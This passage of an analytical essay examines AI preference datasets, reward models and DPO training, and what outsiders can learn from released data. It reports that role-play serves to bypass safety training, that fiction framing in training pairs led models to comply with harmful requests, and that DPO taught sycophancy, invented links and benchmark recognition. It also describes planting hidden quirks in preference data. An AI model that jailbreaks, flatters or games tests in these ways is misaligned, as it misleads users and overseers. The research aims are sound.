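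OpenAI's step labels had a clearer influence on later work. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) tries to do without human labels but still defines the task as finding the first wrong step, which is where PRM800K's labellers stopped. The paper's reason is that "correct" becomes ambiguous once a solution has gone wrong, whereas OpenAI stopped there partly to save labellers' time. The definition can be sensible as well as convenient, but it is rather poorly suited to reasoning models that correct themselves.

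### Where the methods changed

In his November 2026 talk, Lambert said that post-training recipes had changed more in the last year than in the previous three. In 2022 and 2023, the standard recipe had three stages: fine-tuning on examples, training a reward model and reinforcement learning. By 2024, developers had added more stages, including one that rewarded answers a program could check. In 2025, DeepSeek-R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning central. In 2026, developers began to train many specialist models and merge what those models had learned into a single model.

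*Rufus-Air* shows how little of such a recipe now depends on preferences. The reasoning stage alone uses 121,161 prompts, and programs check every answer. The coding stage has 29,405 problems with tests. RLHF is the last of the eight training stages. The developers put it there because a learned reward is easy to exploit and they wanted to limit how long the model trained against it. Outside researchers who build models this way have moved well beyond the HH recipe, though they are following methods that other companies made popular.

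Outside research also departed from the lab's methods in whose preferences it counted. An HH pair records one verdict and no information about the person who gave it. PRISM, the ratings collection that Ghafouri and colleagues used to study inconsistency, links each rating to the person who gave it. *PLURAL* starts from a survey with nationally representative samples in 92 countries and turns people's answers into realistic scenarios. The first version covers 25 countries and preserves differences within and between countries. Training on it brought a model up to 27.7% closer to a target country's survey profile, and 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan judged the adapted answers more representative of their national values.

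An obvious weakness of PLURAL is that the people surveyed never saw the responses that supposedly reflect their views. A language model connected the two. But PLURAL doesn't rely on a few dozen American crowdworkers to represent everybody, which is a more important break with HH-RLHF than a new loss function would be.

### What would show lock-in?

Popularity, familiar vocabulary and shared file formats all have explanations other than dependence on one lab's methods. A ranking reversal would be stronger evidence of dependence. If method A beat method B on HH-RLHF and the field adopted A, but B won on UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer, researchers would have spent years improving methods for the peculiarities of one dataset.

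Two studies give good reason to think that this could happen. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) showed that the choice of test tasks can change which method looks best in several areas of machine learning. Li's study shows how much the ranking of preference-training methods can vary. It put 51 algorithms into one code base, so that only the loss function had to change, and trained Qwen2.5 models on pairs the models had generated themselves from primary-school mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a test of similar problems.

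| Training method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Online reinforcement learning (SGRPO) | 58.0% | not run |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

IPO, KTO and SimPO are variants of DPO, or alternatives to it, that use different loss functions. SimPO was the worst of the methods compared on the small model and the best on the large one, while fine-tuning went from second place to last. Li exaggerates slightly in calling this a complete reversal, because IPO stayed ahead of KTO. The 7B models were also trained with a less resource-intensive method that adjusts only a small set of added weights, but a check on 3B models suggests that this didn't cause the change in ranking.

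Li also reports that the five methods ranked differently on GSM8K and the harder MATH test. That result is much less convincing, because the methods were only 0.54 points apart on MATH, and with 5,000 problems and scores near 27%, the margin of error for a single score is about 1.2 points. The useful finding is that a 19-point spread on problems like the training data almost disappeared on harder ones.

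In a separate experiment, Li trained the small model with DPO and 19 variants of it, five times with each method. No variant was significantly better than plain DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse. The significance test was strict because it corrected for 19 comparisons. ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO and the difference was still not significant, so five runs may have been too few to detect a real gain. Even so, the result raises doubts about the value of the many DPO variants published in 2023 and 2024, which Geng and Lambert (2026) call the "algorithm zoo" in *Research in the Wild*. If most of them make little difference, researchers put a lot of effort into the part of the problem that was easiest to study.

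Li varied the model and the test but not the source of the preferences, so none of this directly tests dependence on Anthropic. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) came a little closer by comparing methods on held-out HH prompts and on 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. A method that collected new judgements during training beat plain DPO on both sets, and its performance dropped less on the unfamiliar UltraFeedback prompts. A test on HH prompts alone would therefore have understated the benefit of fresh data. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* ran DPO variants on UltraFeedback and found that their strengths depended on whether the starting model had already been trained as an assistant.

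Shen and colleagues varied the preference data but not the training method. UltraFeedback gave the best reward models for chat, PKU-SafeRLHF for safety and HH-RLHF for reasoning, regardless of the number of training pairs. Since no dataset was best at everything, success on only one of them is weak evidence for a method. The missing experiment would combine the two designs: train the same ten or so methods on each of these datasets, several times each, and compare how the methods rank. A small version would cost far less than Anthropic's original data collection, since Li's entire study took about 235 hours of processor time.

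Lock-in could also affect which questions researchers study. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how machine-learning researchers use datasets, says benchmarks play a critical role in setting the field's goals and research agendas. If the labs' datasets had this effect, research should have grown on topics where Anthropic or OpenAI supplied data and stagnated on topics where they didn't. Nobody seems to have tested this for preference or step-label data. A test would need to count papers by topic before and after each release and compare the change with that in similar topics that had no dataset.

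Most early work on process reward models was on mathematics, where OpenAI's PRM800K was available, but the dataset may not fully explain that focus. Mathematics also has answer keys, which make automatic labelling possible, and DeepMind had studied step labels there before OpenAI released PRM800K. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* now lists applications in programming, robotics and tasks that combine text with images, but still counts generalisation across fields as an open problem.

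Attacks on assistants are a better test, because Anthropic's transcripts contain no requests for malicious code or role-play as a villain. If the dataset had determined what researchers studied, they would have neglected both. Instead, role-play became one of the best-known ways to get around a model's safety training, and outsiders built collections such as JailBreakLLMs from prompts people were already sharing online. They didn't need a lab to release the data first, because anyone with access to a chatbot could produce it.

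## Can a released dataset replace access to a lab's training process?

Researchers can collect attacks on a chatbot with access to the chatbot alone. To find out which training examples made it easier to attack, they also need the examples, the order of training and the model's earlier versions, because all of these affect the result. A released dataset contains only some of the examples, and it describes models that the company may have stopped using years ago.

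### Why comparisons go out of date

The pair about the squeaking hinge was useful for training an assistant that might suggest calling a joiner. A newer assistant would probably give sound instructions in both its drafts, which might differ only in whether they mention propping up the door before taking out the pin. The old label is still right, but it doesn't help train the newer assistant to choose between those drafts.

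Anthropic's weekly updates are the best-known evidence for the value of fresh data. The first comparison was unfair, because the model with weekly updates also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with datasets of equal size, and a mixture from all three collection rounds beat data from the earliest round alone. This result shows that comparisons on improved versions of a model are worth collecting. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the data's age, because all the data came from one family of models, a third of the winning mixture was still from the earliest round, and both runs covered only helpfulness. Weekly updates also didn't make the reward model reliable. The new models improved, but its scores didn't accurately predict crowdworkers' ratings of them.

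Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested a case closer to an outsider's situation, in which a reward model is used to train a language model it wasn't built for. They used PPO to train Tülu 3 8B, an open model previously trained only on example answers, against each of 17 reward models. Its average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before PPO. Most of the decent reward models raised it to about 60.3, the score of a version trained with DPO, even though those reward models' own benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5.

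Results dropped sharply, however, when the reward model had started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, even though that model and Tülu 3 descend from the same Llama base model. They also dropped when the reward model had learned from a different collection of prompts. These mismatches mattered much less for picking the best of 16 finished answers, where benchmark scores and results had a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models.

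In *Preference Data*, Lambert cites this work, which he co-wrote, as research showing that on-policy data are particularly important. That slightly overstates the result, because the experiment varied the reward model's starting point and its prompts but didn't isolate the effect of who wrote the responses or when. Someone with the HH data can avoid a mismatch in starting points by training a new reward model from the same model that it will later score. A mismatch in prompts is harder to avoid, since American crowdworkers wrote the HH prompts in 2021 and 2022. Running the reinforcement learning on those same prompts would restore the match, but the model would then train on dated questions.

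The result also weakens the easiest check for outsiders, measuring how often a reward model agrees with held-out labels. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes the same problem at Alibaba, where reward models' benchmark scores didn't reliably predict how well the models trained against them would perform. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) even found a negative correlation between the two among the top reward models on the original RewardBench. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a good reward model instead of downloading the model, which is hard to do with only the data.

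Some evidence points the other way. The slides of the RLHF Book's *From Research to Practice* describe the "delta learning hypothesis", the idea that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if both come from weaker models. In one recipe, Tülu 3 8B learned from pairs of responses written by two Qwen models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 1.5 billion. Nobody judged the pairs. The larger model's response was always the chosen one, on the assumption that it was better. Ai2 later deliberately included weak models in the pool for its open model Olmo 3 and used the worst response.

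If a pair's usefulness depends mostly on how much its responses differ, some old pairs could stay useful for a long time. The HH pairs are poor candidates because their responses are unusually similar. Fresh data seem to matter more for reinforcement learning against a reward model than for DPO, but a direct test is missing. A direct test would involve training two copies of a current model, one on comparisons from 2022 and the other on the same number of new comparisons, with the same prompts and settings.

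### Predicting what a dataset will teach

Goodfire's work with Ai2's full release is still the strongest case for releasing more than data. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, used Dolci, the preference dataset behind Olmo 3. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports that Dolci has 259,922 pairs.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) wanted to know what a model would learn from Dolci before they trained it. They ran the dataset's responses through a model that had been fine-tuned but not trained with DPO, and used a *sparse autoencoder* to break the model's internal activity into thousands of features. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable idea, such as refusing a request or citing scripture. They grouped features that tend to be active together, and separately grouped response pairs that covered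 similar subjects.

For each pair, a feature counts as +1 if it is active only in the chosen response, −1 if it is active only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. Averaging over a group of related features gives the pair's lean towards that idea. The prediction for a group of pairs is then

Δ = average lean inside the group − average lean in all other pairs

Suppose the features for refusal have an average lean of −0.3 in pairs about crime fiction and +0.1 everywhere else. The difference, Δ, is −0.4, so training should make the model less likely to refuse requests about crime fiction. Subtracting the lean elsewhere matters because chosen responses may activate more features of every kind, for instance if they are longer.

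The researchers then trained the model with DPO and measured how its responses had changed. The predictions for broad groups of features fitted the changes with an R² of 0.9, where 1 would be perfect. A second version of the method predicts changes on particular kinds of prompt, some of which made up only about 0.1% of the data. Its R² was 0.58. Both tests used prompts from Dolci, so they don't show how well the method predicts behaviour on unfamiliar questions.

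One prediction concerned safety. Some Dolci pairs reward complying with a harmful request and penalise refusing it. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* gives examples that use a fictional setting as the excuse, such as one about a rogue AI that has to find a drug dealer. After DPO, two Llama and two Olmo models with 7 to 70 billion parameters complied with harmful requests more often, although the largest was trained on Ai2's older Tülu 3 pairs instead of Dolci. The models also became less likely to refuse harmless requests, so part of the change was an improvement.

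### Tracing the harm and trying to fix it

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026), an earlier study on Olmo 2, gives clearer figures for individual pairs. The model refused certain harmful requests both before and after DPO, but DPO weakened these refusals when the request included a formatting instruction. When asked to spread lies about a competitor in no more than 50 words, for example, it refused before DPO but often complied afterwards.

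The researchers measured the average difference in the model's internal activity between complying and refusing, then searched the 378,000 training pairs for those whose chosen and rejected responses differed in the same direction. To test whether these pairs were responsible, they changed the data and retrained from the checkpoint just before DPO.

| Change to the training data | Fall in harmful responses |
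|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 closest matches | 63% |
| Swap "chosen" and "rejected" in the closest matches | 78% |
| Remove responses by four of the 20 models that wrote them | 84% |

Swapping the labels slightly lowered the model's score on school mathematics, but the other two changes did not. The search cost about $30 in computing, compared with $500 for having GPT-5-mini read every pair. It was imprecise, though, since 30,000 pairs are 8% of the dataset. The labels were also inconsistent. Many pairs rewarded the model for complying with crude or explicit requests, while another rewarded it for declining to write a sarcastic review of a children's television show.

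The most reliable fix in the later study was *reward shaping*, which leaves the pairs unchanged and adds or subtracts a score for one idea during training. This let the researchers reward refusals of harmful requests directly. It was the only method that fairly consistently increased those refusals without making the models refuse harmless requests more often. In its announcement, Goodfire describes the result as better safety and better performance, and also advertises the product it is building the method into.

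Narrower problems were harder to fix. DPO had taught the model to flatter people who had nonsensical theories of physics, to invent web links on sensitive subjects, to recognise which benchmark a question came from, and to write fan fiction in which characters pass wind in a pond and kill the fish. The best fix for each problem reduced it on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. Removing the fan-fiction pairs didn't stop the model from learning to write such stories. Bhalla and colleagues found a much larger cluster of the same material in the examples used in the earlier fine-tuning stage, which probably explains why.

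*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (Rosser and Lee, 2026) gives another reason for caution. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned an Olmo 3 model on a sample of 25,000 examples, ranked the examples by how much they seemed to contribute to each of seven behaviours, and removed the top 10% or 25%. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random. The model kept telling people that their feelings were valid, although only about 0.2% of the examples contained that kind of phrase. Refusal was the main exception. Their training only approximated Ai2's and didn't include DPO, so their results don't contradict Goodfire's. But they suggest that the behaviour in Goodfire's main success is unusually easy to trace.

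### Which steps needed more than the pairs

Ai2 quotes Leon Bergen, one of the main researchers on the later Goodfire study, who says the team didn't have to guess which part of the process had caused an effect, because they could change one part and compare the outcome with Ai2's official checkpoints. This is true of the Olmo experiments, but much of the study used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. For that part, the team needed Ai2's data and recipe but none of its models.

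| Step | What it required | Possible with the HH data alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Find groups of pairs that reward odd behaviour | The pairs and any open model | Yes |
| Predict and test what the pairs teach | The pairs, an open model and computing | Yes, for a substitute model |
| Show that DPO made the developer's own model less safe | Checkpoints from before and after | No |
| Edit the pairs and repeat the developer's training | The starting checkpoint and the recipe | No |
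| Find the same problem in an earlier stage | The data for that stage | No |
| Blame particular source models | A record of who wrote each response | Only roughly, from the four parts of the release |

Chehbouni and colleagues already did simple versions of the first two steps in their audit of the HH data, but they couldn't tell whether Anthropic's own assistant had developed the same behaviors as their small models.

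PRM800K is even less useful for studying how training against a reward model changes a language model, because OpenAI didn't train its generator against the process reward model (PRM). Outsiders can train a new PRM on the labels and study what it learned, but they can't inspect the PRM OpenAI used to choose which solutions people labeled.

Other groups have used Ai2's releases for work that a preference dataset alone wouldn't allow. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) describes hiding quirks, such as a fondness for Italian food, in roughly 1% to 2% of Olmo 2's preference data and repeating the DPO stage. The researchers also added the same quirks to the finished model by further training, and found that the training method strongly affects how easily model-inspection tools detect a quirk. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) followed the Olmo 3 recipe through fine-tuning and DPO to study an earlier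 stage of training, and *Where do LLM values come from* tracks how Olmo's values change from one checkpoint to the next. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how the team estimated which training documents shaped a model's social reasoning.

Dolci's labels don't come from crowdworkers, so outsiders can't use it to study how a company turns people's judgements into model behaviour. They can currently study either human judgements without the model trained on them, or a complete training process that involves very little human judgement.

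### What companies released later

OpenAI's later releases add information about people rather than about training. *Collective Alignment 1*, from August 2025, came from a study in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked responses to questions involving values, and it includes details of the participants' backgrounds. In January 2026 OpenAI used the same study for a second dataset. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how each participant saw up to 20 prompts, ranked four responses to each, and rated six criteria for a good response from −10 to 10. Participants could also write their own criteria. After cleaning, the dataset has 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

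An HH pair doesn't record why someone chose one answer over another. If the question is about universal basic income, the reason might be the answer's length, its politics or its use of evidence. In CoVal, participants wrote criteria for answers on this topic, asking for results from real trials, arguments on both sides and no hint that poorer people are lazy. The criteria can also show where preferences conflict. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to leave out religious commentary and another is to include the Islamic context.

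Data on participants' backgrounds can show whether a preference differs between groups. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A. A reward model treats this as a weak preference, but support might be 90% in one country and 30% in another. If a dataset records participants' countries, which the HH pairs don't, a researcher can distinguish this split from a weak preference in both countries, then decide whether one answer should serve both.

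The OpenAI researchers weighted each criterion by multiplying its average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion with an average rating of 6 has a weight of 12 if 16 people rated it, but 6 if only one person did. A response's score is the total weight of the criteria it met, divided by the highest possible total. The researchers tested the scores on 140 of the prompts with 982 people, 297 of them new to the project.

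Individual participants preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time, which is only modestly better than guessing, partly because people disagree with one another. The scores ordered about 75% of the pairs the same way as the participants' combined ranking. A shorter version of the dataset, with at most four compatible criteria per prompt, did equally well.

The 75% figure may overstate the agreement. For each prompt, one of the three responses was a rewrite designed to meet more of the criteria, so the test partly measured whether people liked answers written to their specifications. On the original responses, the scores agreed with the combined ranking on only 61% of pairs, and the figure for the short version was 58%. The original responses differed more in score, which should have made them easier to rank. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the two tests are hard to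 compare because they used different kinds of response.

OpenAI didn't present either release as the data it trains its models on. A language model wrote CoVal's prompts and responses, and OpenAI describes the dataset as a tool for research and diagnosis that reflects the participants' views, not the company's. Outsiders can therefore learn more about disagreement from CoVal than from HH-RLHF, but less about how a commercial assistant came to behave as it does.

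NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 is a more direct successor to the HH data. It has human preferences on newer responses, covers several languages and includes programming and science, so it addresses some of the ways the HH data has aged. Anthropic's public datasets since 2022 have mostly been test questions, survey material and statistics on Claude use. None appears to be a new set of human comparisons for training.

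### Why labs keep current data private

One obstacle to release is the vendor's contract, which often forbids publication. According to Lambert, vendors court well-known AI companies to improve their own reputation. A large lab should therefore be able to negotiate the right to publish before it signs, but that wouldn't cover data it has already bought.

Cost is a weaker reason for withholding data than it seems, because a company pays for its comparisons whether or not it publishes them. The extra expense of publishing is in checking and documenting them. Lambert thinks companies probably spend millions of dollars on data that never contribute to a final model. Companies could start by releasing some of that data. It might be poor, but researchers who study labelling mistakes would still want it.

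Competition is a better reason to withhold the data. Rivals could learn from current comparisons where the newest model fails and how its developer wants it to behave. Delaying release by a year or two would remove most of this risk, especially if preference data age as quickly as Lambert believes, but by then the data would also be too old to help an outsider train a good model. They would still be enough for an audit, because checking whether the labels followed the company's published principles doesn't require the latest data.

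Privacy matters most when the comparisons come from customers, and chat products now often ask users which of two answers they prefer. Removing names from these conversations isn't enough if other details identify someone. Companies can instead publish work by paid participants who know it may become public, as Anthropic did, or use invented prompts like those in CoVal. Neither kind of data shows what people ask an assistant in private, and those conversations may contain the most interesting failures.

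The risk of misuse justifies holding back some data but not all of it. People can use a list of attacks that work on a current model until the developer fixes the weakness, whereas preference comparisons between two speeches for a retiring colleague carry hardly any such risk. A company could publish the harmless material, delay the rest, and let selected researchers see the attacks sooner under an agreement. If the company selects those researchers itself, it may pass over its critics.

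### Data, models and joint projects

Each form of access suits different questions.

| Access | What an outsider can find out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A preference dataset | Who judged, how consistent the labels are, how two training methods compare on the same pairs | What the lab's model learned from it |
| Use of a finished model | How a current assistant behaves, including under attack | Which part of training caused the behaviour |
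| A complete open release such as Olmo | Which stage or which pairs caused a behaviour, and whether a fix works | Whether a leading commercial model would react in the same way |
| A joint project with a lab | The causes of behaviour in a current commercial model | Whatever the lab leaves out of the agreement |

Joint projects with labs can answer the most ambitious questions, but other researchers usually can't repeat the work, and a lab can decline to take part in a study that might embarrass it. Public datasets avoid both problems. Anthropic, for example, had no say over whether its HH data was audited.

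OpenAI used the criteria in CoVal to score five models from the GPT-5 family. Four were released versions, so an outsider with the dataset could run much the same test on them. The fifth, which scored lowest, was an internal version that complies more often with potentially harmful requests. Comparing it with the public versions gives a rough idea of how the restraint it lacks affects agreement with the participants' criteria, but outsiders can make that comparison only if OpenAI gives them access to the internal model.
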